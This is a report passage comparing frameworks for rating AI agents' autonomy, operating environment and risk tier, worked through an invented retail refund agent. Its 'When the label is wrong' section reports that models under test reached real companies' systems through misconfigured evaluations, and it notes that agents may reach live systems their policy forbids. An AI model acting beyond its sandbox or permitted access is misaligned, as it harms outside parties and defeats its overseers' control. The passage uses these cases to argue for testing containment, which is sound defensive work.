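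Autonomy certificates could help an issuer or developer decide what to test most closely, such as long-term planning in agents certified for level 4 or 5, or how agents certified for level 2 or 3 ask for help. They could also help people choose which agents to combine. In a group of only level 1 agents, each would wait for someone to give it work, while a group of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people found the group hard to steer or correct.

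The proposal was published without a trial and has several weaknesses. Tests can show that an agent exceeded its level, but passing them doesn't prove that it never will. Because prompts are part of the certified specification, a retailer that reworded its agent's instructions every week might have to renew the certificate each time. A level 4 certificate also gives little information about a user who approves everything without reading it, a problem Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

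They also warn that a lower level of autonomy doesn't necessarily mean lower risk. In their example, a level 5 agent can earn money by itself, while a level 4 agent can do so only after a user approves. In a safety test without a user, only the level 5 agent would succeed. But if approving the level 4 agent takes a single click, the two are about equally risky.

### Reading autonomy from an agent's code

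Testing an agent by running it costs money, and the agent may do harm during the test. Cihon and colleagues instead tried to assess autonomy by reading the agent's orchestration code, the software that passes requests and results between the language model, its tools and the user. A reviewer can check this code before the agent goes into service, and could in principle check many agents this way.

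They scored five attributes, each as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two of these, actions and environment, concern the agent's possible impact. An agent scores lower on actions if it can only converse, middle if it can use a set of prepared tools, and higher if it can run any code. It scores lower on environment if there are tight limits on what it can reach, middle if it runs in a closed software container, and higher if it has open access to the internet and the computer it runs on.

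The other three attributes concern oversight. Orchestration scores low if the developer fixed the sequence of steps in advance, and high if the agents can keep interacting without limit. The "human-in-the-loop" score depends on whether the agent always consults users, consults them only about when to stop, or never consults them. Observability depends on whether users get a dashboard or explanation, only a log, or nothing.

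Cihon and colleagues demonstrated the method on AutoGen, a popular open-source toolkit for building agents. Many of the attributes can be scored from its settings. One setting controls requests for human input and can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen and agreed on a final score for each attribute. Eight of the ten applications could run any code, seven had open access to their environment and seven never consulted the user. All ten kept at least a log. Most developers had left AutoGen's standard settings for human oversight in place, which suggests that the people who write a toolkit greatly influence how autonomous other people's agents are. Exceptions included Composio, which consistently ran code outside the protective container.

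The study shows that reviewers can get useful information from code, but it is a pilot, covering only ten applications from one toolkit. The three researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They agreed less about actions, where kappa was 0.30. Actions were harder to judge partly because developers can add their own tools or a second toolkit, which don't appear in the AutoGen settings.

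Mixed systems are also hard to score, as two of the applications show. Cihon and colleagues explain that Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which answers questions from data, each have one sub-agent that involves a person and others that don't. Their scoring rule puts such systems in the middle category, but their results list Dream Team among the applications that never consult the user and GraphRAG among those that always do.

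Code inspection can't show how an agent behaves with real users, or what behaviour emerges only in a complicated setting. A reviewer who read only the agent's code would also miss the retailer's €50 limit if it were in the payment system. The pilot also left out how specific the agent's goals are and what happens when the agent fails. The human-in-the-loop score doesn't settle every comparison either. Cihon and colleagues compare an agent that needs approval after trying several ways to find information with one that needs approval after every mouse click, and conclude that which is more autonomous may depend on which actions need approval.

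Their definition of autonomy is also broader than that of Feng and colleagues, who treat access to tools separately. Feng and colleagues rate an unsupervised calculator agent as highly autonomous, but it would not get the top score for actions under the broader definition.

### The refund agent on several scales

The retailer could set up its refund agent in three ways. The draft version prepares a decision when a clerk asks for one. The clerk can change the decision and makes the payment herself. The approval version works through the queue of requests by itself and pays each refund once a clerk has approved it. The limit version pays refunds of up to €50 without approval, submits larger ones for approval, and keeps a log that clerks can consult. The table applies the published definitions to these invented cases, using Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels to classify the decision.

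| | Draft version | Approval version | Limit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' level | 1 (operator) | 4 (approver) | 4 (approver) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Acquiring information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysing information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Deciding (ten-level scale) | 4 | 5 | 8 up to €50, 5 above |
| Acting | Manual | Automatic after approval | Automatic, after approval above €50 |

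A supplier could call any of the three versions "level 4". The draft version is at level 4 of the ten-level scale because it suggests one option, the approval version is at level 4 of the user-role scale, and the limit version is at level 4 of both scales for AI agents. A level's position on its scale can be just as misleading as its number. Lassiter and Bent also describe a four-step OECD scale that puts a system that acts only after a person approves at the second-lowest step, whereas Feng and colleagues put the approver role at the second-highest of five levels.

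Some of the table's placements are debatable. If the draft version only prepares a text, an assessor might count that as one task and rate it level 1 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The table lists it at level 2 because they rated ChatGPT-3.5 at that level, and ChatGPT-3.5 also leaves people to act on what it writes.

The approval version is harder to assign to a level. Feng and colleagues write that even a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and they list approval before actions among the controls for level 1. But their level 1 user also plans the work. Here the agent handles the whole case and the clerk only signs it off, which fits their description of an approver.

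The user-role scale also puts the approval and limit versions at the same level, although they leave clerks with very different amounts of work. If 1,700 of the 2,000 daily requests are for €50 or less, clerks decide all 2,000 with the approval version but only 300 with the limit version. From the draft version to the approval version, the level rises from 1 to 4, even though a clerk still decides every refund. Looking at the functions separately shows more clearly that the agent now makes the payment and that the decision function has moved by one step.

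No single number fully describes the version with a limit, because the clerk is an observer of small refunds and an approver of large ones. The retailer could record two entries, one for refunds up to €50 and one for those above.

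## Why classify the operating environment as well?

The refund agent's autonomy level stays the same wherever the retailer installs it, but the damage it can do varies greatly. One version pays refunds of up to €50 without approval. Suppose a faulty update makes it accept every claim within that limit, and by the end of the day it has accepted 300 claims, averaging €20 each, that it should have refused.

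If the agent works on a test copy of the order database, a developer restores the copy from a backup to remove the 300 wrong entries. If it works on an internal system that records refunds and pays them automatically each night, staff who notice in time can stop the payment run and then spend 25 hours correcting the 300 records, at five minutes each. If it works on the live payment system, €6,000 has already gone to customers, and the retailer has to ask for it back. The agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale in all three cases.

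### Difficulty and harm

People who classify environments use the word "environment" in two senses. One is how hard it is to act well in a setting, which depends on how varied the setting is, how quickly it changes and how much of it the agent cannot see. The other is how much harm an action can do there, which depends on which systems and people the action reaches, how sensitive the data are and whether anyone can undo the result.

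The difficulty of a setting doesn't determine how much harm an agent can do there. Any refund agent might fail in a simulated shop where software customers generate new false claims every hour, but its mistakes would harm nobody. An agent with access to the retailer's real customer records might need only one short command to delete them.

Difficulty mainly affects the probability of harm and reach mainly affects its severity, so a risk assessment needs both. They also need different safeguards. The retailer could handle difficult claims by testing the agent on more of them or sending unusual ones to a clerk. It could limit the harm from a wrong payment by capping the amount or delaying the transfer.

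### Rating how difficult an environment is

In 2003 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a series of workshops to define autonomy for unmanned vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the working group's method, which rates a vehicle on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people. Only independence from people counts as the autonomy level, and the other two give it context. The group's example was a washing machine, which needs nobody during a wash cycle but does not deserve a high rating for that alone.

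One of the group's measures of environmental complexity is the "solution ratio", the number of choices open to a robot divided by the number of correct ones. In the middle of a flat field, a robot can drive in any direction without trouble, so the ratio is 1. If no choice is correct, the ratio is infinite. An agent handling a refund claim might be able to pay in full, pay half, send a replacement or refuse. If only one of these is right, the ratio is 4 in both the test copy and the live payment system, because it doesn't measure the consequences of a wrong choice.

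The ratio also leaves out some of the difficulty. A vehicle crossing a bridge may have only one route, and so a ratio of 1, whether the bridge is wide or barely wider than its wheels. Huang and colleagues therefore add a separate grade for how tight the route is. They also point out that a large vehicle can cross a ditch that stops a small one, but can't use a narrow bridge that the small one can. An environment's difficulty depends partly on the system, so a rating made for one system may not suit another. Several of the scales were left undefined, so the method was still a proposal in 2007.

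*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent framework from the University of York and its partners, rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight axes and plots the scores on a radar chart, a web-shaped diagram with one spoke for each axis. Two axes concern design (how little the engineers specified in advance and how well the system adapts). Two concern the breadth and depth of the system's tasks, two concern its independence from human intervention and from human oversight, and two describe its environment.

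Environmental diversity depends on how many types of thing the environment contains, including people, objects, physical conditions and rules, and on how much they interact. At level 0 the system is alone, at level 4 there are many types with many interactions, and at level 5 both are unbounded. Environmental dynamism depends on the frequency, speed and size of changes. At level 1 all three are low, at level 3 all three are medium, and at level 5 at least two are high.

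The refund agent deals with customers, clerks, parcels, order records, a payment system and the retailer's rules, which all affect one another, so level 4 for diversity seems fair. New messages arrive all day, but each changes little, which suggests level 4 for dynamism too. A test copy of this environment, frozen last month, would score 0 for dynamism. But if the retailer also fed every live request into the test copy, both environments would have the same variety and change and get the same two ratings, although the agent pays out money only in the live one.

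Porter and colleagues count only the parts of the environment that a system can perceive. A customer might miss a rent payment because her refund went to someone else, but this would not affect the rating if the agent could not detect it.

The two environment axes are also ambiguous. Porter and colleagues define them as a system's *ability* to work in a varied or changing setting, but their level descriptions are about the setting itself. If the retailer put a poor agent into a chaotic market, the definition would suggest a low rating and the level descriptions a high one. Their instruction to rate the system as its owner intends to deploy it supports the high rating. A high environment rating on the chart is therefore not proof that the system copes well.

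Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the framework on systems such as robotaxis and medical triage tools. All nine people in the second round said the two environment axes took "some effort" at most, and 15 of the 16 thought the framework could be useful in their work. The trial did not test whether two people would give the same system the same ratings.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes seven dimensions: function, role (specialist or generalist), predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. Environments range from simple to complex. In a simple environment, the agent has complete information, outcomes are predictable and no other actors matter. A bank's fraud detection agent works in a more complex environment because it cannot observe customers' intentions and criminals keep changing their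 methods.

The paper's worked example is a robot vacuum cleaner, a specialist with medium autonomy and low authority. The paper rates its environment as "moderate" because of "occasional dynamic obstacles", which could be people or pets. In a shorter article, the World Economic Forum (2025) calls the same machine's environment "relatively simple". The difference hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, but it shows that the same environment can be rated differently when a scale defines only its two ends.

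### Stating the limits in advance

In automated driving, a manufacturer states the conditions in which its system should work, called the operational design domain, rather than rating how difficult the roads are. A level 4 car can drive without a human fallback only inside that domain, so its level means little until the manufacturer describes the domain.

The retailer could define a similar domain for its refund agent, limited to claims in English, for parcels delivered in the past 30 days, with a complete order record. A claim in Polish would fall outside the domain and go to a clerk. These limits make the agent's work easier without improving the agent, and they give testers a definite set of cases to cover. The World Economic Forum likewise suggests reducing risk by keeping a robot in a controlled zone or a software agent in a sandbox.

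A stated domain helps only if something detects when the agent has left it. A program can easily check a delivery date, but it would struggle to check that no organised fraud is under way, since fraudsters try to look like ordinary customers. A stated domain also may not indicate how much harm the agent could do. The retailer's three conditions could hold in both the test copy and the live payment system. To limit the damage, the retailer would have to add conditions on what the agent can reach, such as allowing payments only to the card used for the purchase.

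### Rating how much harm an action can do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come closer to measuring harm with a dimension they call efficacy, an agent's power to affect its environment. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change with the kind of environment it acts in. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who interpret or act on its output. In a physical environment, it moves or changes real objects directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish these environments by how long changes last, whether anyone can reverse them and how they affect others.

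| What the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (observation only) | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| A little, usually locally and temporarily | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| A substantial amount, with lasting effects | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Almost everything | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

AlphaGo gets an efficacy level of E.1 because it affects nothing beyond a game of Go. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because it can influence people but cannot act without them, and Waymo's car gets E.4 because it moves through real traffic. AlphaGo has a higher autonomy level than ChatGPT-3.5 but a lower efficacy level, which is a good reason to record the two separately.

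The table has no column for the refund agent when it pays customers directly through the live system. The test copy belongs in the simulated column, and a version that only drafts decisions for a clerk who makes the payments belongs in the mediated column. But the live agent is not in a simulation, no person carries out its decisions, and it moves no physical object. The closest precedent is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate E.3 because it acts mainly through people but can also operate software directly. An agent with almost complete control over a simulated world is also rated E.3, so a manager could not tell from the rating alone whether real money was at stake.

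The top row of the table also needs care, because an agent that can only observe gets E.0 everywhere, whether it reads invented records or customers' home addresses. If it can report what it reads, it can reveal an address to the wrong person. An assessor should therefore check where a "read-only" agent sends its answers before placing it in that row. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their levels as a heuristic, and suggest that speed, scale and thresholds for reversibility could improve them.

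The World Economic Forum's framework covers most of the potential for harm under its authority dimension, which runs from read-only access to full administrative control. Its article contrasts the vacuum cleaner with a personal assistant that needs much more scrutiny because it can read sensitive data on several platforms and act for its user. This works if the assessor records which real systems the permissions give access to. An entry that says only "may issue refunds up to €50" would be the same for the test copy and the live system, and the environment rating may be the same too.

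### One score or several?

An organisation that has rated a system on several axes can keep the ratings apart as a profile or combine them into one score. A combined score can hide differences between systems. Huang and colleagues give the example of three possible designs, rated for mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. The designs score 5, 5 and 5; 2, 5 and 8; and 7, 2 and 6, so each has a total of 15.

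The design that scores 2, 5 and 8 does simple jobs almost alone, while the one that scores 7, 2 and 6 does complicated jobs in easy surroundings. A manager who wanted to send a vehicle onto rough ground would have to rule out the design that scores 2 for its environment, but she couldn't tell which one that was from the total, which is 15 for both. Huang and colleagues left open whether such a total is useful, but reported a general consensus in the working group that a single index is oversimplified.

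Adding ratings together can even push a score in the wrong direction. Suppose two systems work in an environment at INSYTE's highest level of dynamism, 5. One adapts well and scores 5 for adaptiveness, and the other cannot adapt at all and scores 0. The sum is 10 for the adaptable system and 5 for the rigid one, although the rigid one is more likely to fail. A participant in the INSYTE trial praised the framework for exposing this kind of mismatch between a rigidly specified system and a very dynamic world. Huang and colleagues similarly suggested that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the vehicle can do.

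A profile preserves these combinations, but it is harder to turn into a decision. Eight axes with six levels each allow about 1.7 million profiles, so no company could write a rule for every one. A manager also cannot rank two profiles when each is higher on some axis, unless she decides which axis matters more.

The radar chart does not solve this, although participants in the trial liked it. The area of the shape depends on the order of the axes as well as the ratings. Four 5s on neighbouring axes and four 0s on the rest enclose a large area, but the area is zero if the 5s and 0s alternate. A large shape also does not necessarily mean high risk, since greater adaptiveness can make a system safer.

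A single score makes it easier for a manager to rank 200 agents for review or set a threshold for sending them to a board. A profile is more useful for choosing safeguards, because each axis points to a different one. Rapid change is a reason to repeat tests often, and access to live payments is a reason for a cap. The retailer could apply rules to single axes without any formula, for example by requiring an hourly limit for every agent with access to live payments, whatever its other ratings. It would then use a combined score only to decide which agents to review first.

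### When the label is wrong

All of these ratings depend on knowing where the system actually acts. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had reached real companies' systems through misconfigured evaluations, which means the models were acting in a different environment from the one the testers had assumed.

A finer scale would not have prevented this. An assessor who believed a test was closed could have followed Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions correctly and still put the model in their simulated column. INSYTE has a similar weakness, because its users rate the *intended* environment. Porter and colleagues suggest comparing the intended ratings with the system's later operation, but by then a model may already have reached someone else's computers.

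Someone should try to disprove the label "test environment" before anyone relies on it. For the refund agent, a tester could log in with the agent's credentials and try to contact an outside website and the live payment system. Both attempts should fail if the label is correct. The tester should repeat them through each of the agent's tools, because a tool may run on another computer with wider access. As Reavis warned, an agent may have access to live systems that its policy forbids, so reading the policy is not enough.

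The tester also has to check what data the copy contains and where it goes. If the copy contains real names and addresses, a leak harms real people. If another program collects new entries from the copy every night and emails the customers concerned, the agent can affect those customers even with no outside connection of its own. If the label describes mistakes as reversible, she should test this by restoring the copy from its backup, because an untested backup is weak evidence that anyone can undo the agent's actions.

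No one person can check all this. The World Economic Forum expects the supplier of an agent to document the system and the organisation that adopts it to assess the risks of deploying it. The supplier can list the tools the refund agent calls, but only the retailer knows which systems its own passwords give access to. Within the retailer, the team that built the agent knows it best but gains most from a low classification. It would make sense for that team to describe the environment and for the security team to test the description.

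The people who run the live payment system should also check their own records for requests from the test copy, since they may see traffic the testers missed. The retailer cannot read the records of systems that belong to other companies, so it has to block every outgoing connection from the test copy except those it has approved, and log every attempt.

The checks also go out of date, because a new tool or password can quickly open a closed environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook that follows up the 2025 paper, proposes an "operational mandate" for each deployment. The retailer could use it to record the environment, the date of the last test and the name of the tester.

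Until someone has done these tests, the retailer should classify the environment as live. Porter and colleagues similarly say that an assessor who cannot decide between two neighbouring levels on their scale can choose the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk. Mistaking a closed test for a live system loses the retailer some time on unnecessary precautions, but after the opposite mistake it may leave out the payment cap and the hourly limit when the agent can spend real money.

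## How do the classifications become a risk tier?

To turn a description of a system into a risk tier, an organisation needs a rule for combining the facts. The EU's AI Act uses lists of purposes, ARC takes the highest of twelve scores, and a formula written for banks multiplies some scores and adds others. ExxonMobil grades capability first, then chooses what to permit. In this section, the refund agent pays refunds of up to €50 by itself and sends larger ones to a clerk.

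### Lists of purposes: the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* starts with whether the software is an AI system and what purpose its provider has specified. The Act does not cover every automated decision, and it probably does not cover the script that pays a refund whenever the warehouse scans a parcel. It does cover the refund agent, which runs on a language model, so the assessor moves on to the Act's lists.

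Article 5 lists prohibited practices, some with exceptions. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Other prohibitions require a judgement about harm. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An ordinary refund agent clearly falls outside these prohibitions, but one that talked confused elderly customers out of large, valid claims might not.

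An AI system can be classed as high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first applies to products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. The AI system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require assessment by an outside body before sale. Software can be a safety component even if the provider describes it as serving another purpose. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software whose stated purpose is to save energy by making a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. It counts as a safety component because its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

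The second route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count. Refunding a pair of shoes isn't one of them, so the retailer's agent is not high-risk, whether its refund limit is €50 or €5,000. The same software would probably be high-risk if the retailer used it to decide which customers were creditworthy enough to buy now and pay later.

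A system on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* describes four kinds of work that can qualify:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment
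- preparing for an assessment that falls under Annex III

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating their personal characteristics from their data. A program that removes duplicate job applications could qualify, but one that uses applicants' histories to predict who will perform well could not. Providers decide for themselves whether the exception applies, and Patrick Sullivan of the compliance company A-LIGN told ITPro that most of them will get Article 6(3) wrong.

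Adding a person to the process is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class. Popescu (2026), in *The EU's New "High-Risk AI" Rulebook*, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid that class just by calling its system "assistive" or "human-in-the-loop". How people actually reach the decision also matters. On the autonomy scales, by contrast, an approval step usually lowers the level.

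Article 50 adds transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content. The retailer's agent would have to tell customers who chat with it that it is AI, unless this was already obvious. Official summaries often show these duties as a separate tier between high and minimal risk, but Gasiola and colleagues leave that tier out, citing legal scholars who argue that it is not a distinct level of risk. A high-risk system can also have transparency duties, so an assessor has to check Article 50 whatever the result under Article 6.

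The dates changed in 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its publisher has since updated, gives the current schedule:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the transparency duties |
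| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added in 2026, and the marking duty for content generators already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The Commission's guidance on Article 6 is not final either. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The draft is not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, expects the final version by the end of 2026.

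The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but a company following these steps never multiplies the two. Gasiola and colleagues describe the method as "severity-first". Legislators listed uses that could seriously affect people's rights, and probability enters mostly afterwards, for example when a provider argues under Article 6(3) that harm is unlikely. A method based only on expected harm could put a catastrophic but very improbable use in the lowest class. The lists avoid this, but they miss any harmful use that nobody has put on them.

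### The highest score: ARC

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, scores an agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The table shows the refund agent's scores, assuming that the agent remembers a conversation only until it closes the claim and that the retailer owns the payment system.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
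|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | It pays small refunds alone, but clerks can intervene |
| Decision scope | 1 | It decides only about refunds |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | One refund does not lead to another |
| Action authority | 3 | It carries out payments |
| System reach | 2 | It uses several internal systems |
| Blast radius | 3 | It deals with the public |
| Persistence | 2 | It remembers the current conversation |
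| Reversibility | 2 | The retailer can recover some wrong payments |
| Control authority | 1 | It directs no other agents |
| Data sensitivity | 2 | It reads confidential order records |
| Aggregation risk | 1 | It does not combine data across customers |
| Data egress paths | 2 | It sends messages and payment instructions |

A 3 on any dimension makes an agent high-risk, whatever its average score. So does level 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, which the assessor records separately. The refund agent's scores add up to 22, an average of 1.83, but two of them are 3s, so it is high-risk. Its controls could include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to a regulator, and the board might have to approve it.

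ARC calls this the "critical dimension" approach. It is meant to stop an average from hiding a serious danger, and it does. An agent that scores 3 for data sensitivity and 1 for everything else averages only 1.17 but is rated high-risk, which is probably right if it reads patients' medical records. An agent that scores 2 on all twelve dimensions averages 2.0 but is rated only medium-risk.

The rule's drawback is that it separates agents poorly. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each allow 531,441 profiles (3 to the power of 12). Of these, 527,345, or 99.2%, contain at least one 3 and are therefore high-risk. Of the other 4,096 (2 to the power of 12), 4,095 are medium-risk and only one, with a 1 on every dimension, is low-risk. These are counts of possible profiles, not real systems, and a company whose agents mostly summarise public documents might have very few in the high tier.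 Still, of the seven types of agent ARC gives as examples, four are high-risk, three are medium-risk and none are low-risk.

The average is also redundant, although according to ARC it helps to separate low risk from medium, with a cut-off of 1.5. An agent whose twelve scores are all 1 has an average of 1, and a single 2 makes an agent medium-risk whatever the average, so the average never changes the tier. A separate provision lets autonomy levels 3 and 4 raise a "borderline" case from low to medium, but ARC does not define "borderline".

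Because most of the scores don't affect the tier, the retailer can do little to lower it by adding safeguards. If a clerk approved every refund, the autonomy score would fall from 2 to 1, but the agent would stay high-risk. No dimension measures the size of a payment either, so lowering the limit from €50 to €5 might change nothing. An assessor could argue that an agent with such a small limit lacks the "full transaction execution authority" required for a 3 in action authority and should score 2, but the blast radius would still be 3.

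ARC's payments example shows how much depends on such readings. Its agents carry out purchases, payments and claims, which the rubric would seem to rate 3 for action authority, but the example gives them a 1 and classes them as medium-risk, with an average of 1.25. The authors name subjective scoring as a limitation. They present the scores as illustrations and report no trial in which other people used the rubric. They discuss whether the rule is too strict, citing voice technology that the British health service adopted despite its high-risk features. They argue that early attention to dangerous features helps good products last, which may be true, but they offer no evidence that this rule has that effect.

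### A formula: the Degree of Autonomy score

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a numerical score for AI agents at financial institutions. It has three inputs:

- Impact (I) runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm that a wrong or manipulated output could cause. The head of the business line sets it and the chief risk officer countersigns.
- Autonomy (A) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.
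- Tool complexity (T) adds up weights for the agent's tools, to a maximum of 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads from outside adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5 and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5.

The risk score is R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T, which can reach 38. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in Tier 1, a score from 15.2 up to 28.5 in Tier 2, and a lower score in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the most dangerous tier here but the least dangerous in ARC.

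The refund agent fits autonomy level 4, where people handle exceptions and nobody reviews routine actions. It has one tool for reading orders (0.5) and one for making payments (5), so T is 5.5. For impact, Narayanan and Nagaraj give 5 to an agent whose recommendations inform an important human decision and 10 to one that can write directly to a trading system without confirmation. If the retailer chooses 6, the score is 0.6 × (4 × 6) + 0.4 × 5.5 = 16.6, which is Tier 2. If it chooses 5, the score is 14.2, which is Tier 3. A one-point difference in the impact rating therefore changes the tier and the amount of testing required. A Tier 1 agent must pass tests against malicious instructions and supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning, while a Tier 3 agent needs only checks on its outputs.

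The cap on tools keeps an agent from scoring high just because it has many tools. One hypothetical agent in the paper searches company documents with 60 read-only tools, and has an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding the weights would give it 32 points and make it look more dangerous than most of the bank, whereas the formula gives it 9.2.

Adding tools can be enough to raise an agent's tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj claim that a wide range of tools alone never can. An agent with an impact of 6 and an autonomy of 4 scores 14.4 without tools, which is Tier 3. Five read-only internal tools add one point and move it to Tier 2. Tools contribute at most 8 points, however, so they cannot reach the Tier 2 cut-off without points from the other inputs.

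Human approval has a much larger effect. An agent with an autonomy of 1 can score no more than 0.6 × 10 + 8 = 14, so it always falls in the lowest tier, even if it moves the bank's largest sums. This is reasonable only if the person approving each transfer reliably notices bad ones.

The paper tests other parts of its system in a simulation with 17 invented agents. When one agent failed, the software blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running. The software also detected artificial changes in the agents' reasoning. Neither result shows whether agents with higher scores cause more harm. Testing that would require records of real agents and the losses they caused.

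### Why multiplying scores can mislead

An autonomy scale puts systems in order, but its steps are not equal in size. Multiplying the step numbers treats them as measured quantities, so the result can depend on which numbers someone chose for the steps.

Suppose one agent scores 8 for impact and 3 for autonomy, and another scores 5 for both. Multiplying the scores gives 24 and 25, so the second agent ranks higher. If the five autonomy levels are renumbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, with the same order and descriptions, the products become 32 and 30. The first agent then ranks higher, although neither agent has changed.

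The risk matrices (or risk maps) that many companies use have a related weakness. Louis Anthony Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that they can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. A two-by-two matrix is enough to show how. Let probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, with "low" below 0.5 and "high" above it, and let a loss of 1 stand for €100,000.

| | Probability | Loss | Cell | Expected loss |
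|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.51 | €51,000 | High probability, high loss | €26,010 |
| Risk B | 0.49 | €100,000 | Low probability, high loss | €49,000 |

The matrix ranks A above B, although A's expected loss is only about half as large. A manager who started with the red cell would spend the budget on the wrong risk. Adding rows and columns reduces the error, but each cell still covers a range of values, so the matrix will still rank some pairs in the wrong order. Cox found that matrices do worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, and that their rankings can then be worse than random. Many risks that companies face follow this pattern, including the refund agent's everyday mistakes and its rare frauds.

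The choice of row can be arbitrary. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a probability means little until someone has defined the event. Suppose the refund agent has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking a customer's address each time it handles a claim. At 2,000 claims a day, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 52%. Both figures are correct, and a team that wanted a green cell could report the first. The team could also avoid collecting data on leaks and report that none had happened.

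*How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve Their Use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 participants, on how people read these grids. A matrix did not always help people understand risks better than plain text. When each step on the scale stood for a much larger jump than the last, people understood the matrix better if the labels showed this. But the better designs did not change which risks people chose to reduce, and participants still preferred to lower a risk's impact rather than its likelihood.

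Colour can affect decisions too. In *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?* (2023), Proto, Recchia and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reducing risk, or say how much they would pay for them. People tended to value a reduction more if it moved a risk across a colour boundary, such as from red to amber. This effect was stronger among, or limited to, people who were good with numbers. Proto and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and suggested that designers consider leaving colour out. Neither study was about AI systems, and a committee that discusses a matrix for an hour may behave differently from individuals online.

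Defenders of matrices value them mainly for helping people from different disciplines discuss risk, the benefit that Jordan and colleagues described. A matrix also makes a team state likelihood and severity separately, which can reveal that an engineer and a lawyer have different accidents in mind. This defence is compatible with Cox's mathematics, and he recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements inside them carefully rather than banning them. The retailer could use a matrix to find out where its staff disagree, then compare estimates in euros before deciding what to spend. Even rough estimates of €26,000 and €49,000 would show which risk is larger.

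### Two steps: ExxonMobil's capability and permission

Zheng and colleagues grade a system's capability from C1 to C5 and its permission from A1 to A5. They cap permission at the level of capability instead of adding or multiplying the grades, so a C3 system may go no higher than A3.

| Grade | Capability (C): what the system can do | Permission (A): what the company allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called | Do one bounded task each time a person calls it |
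| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without supervision of each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make and carry out decisions within an approved policy |

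At A3, a person must approve the system's actions, the actions must be reversible, or the company must have some other way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues expect most systems to stay between A1 and A3.

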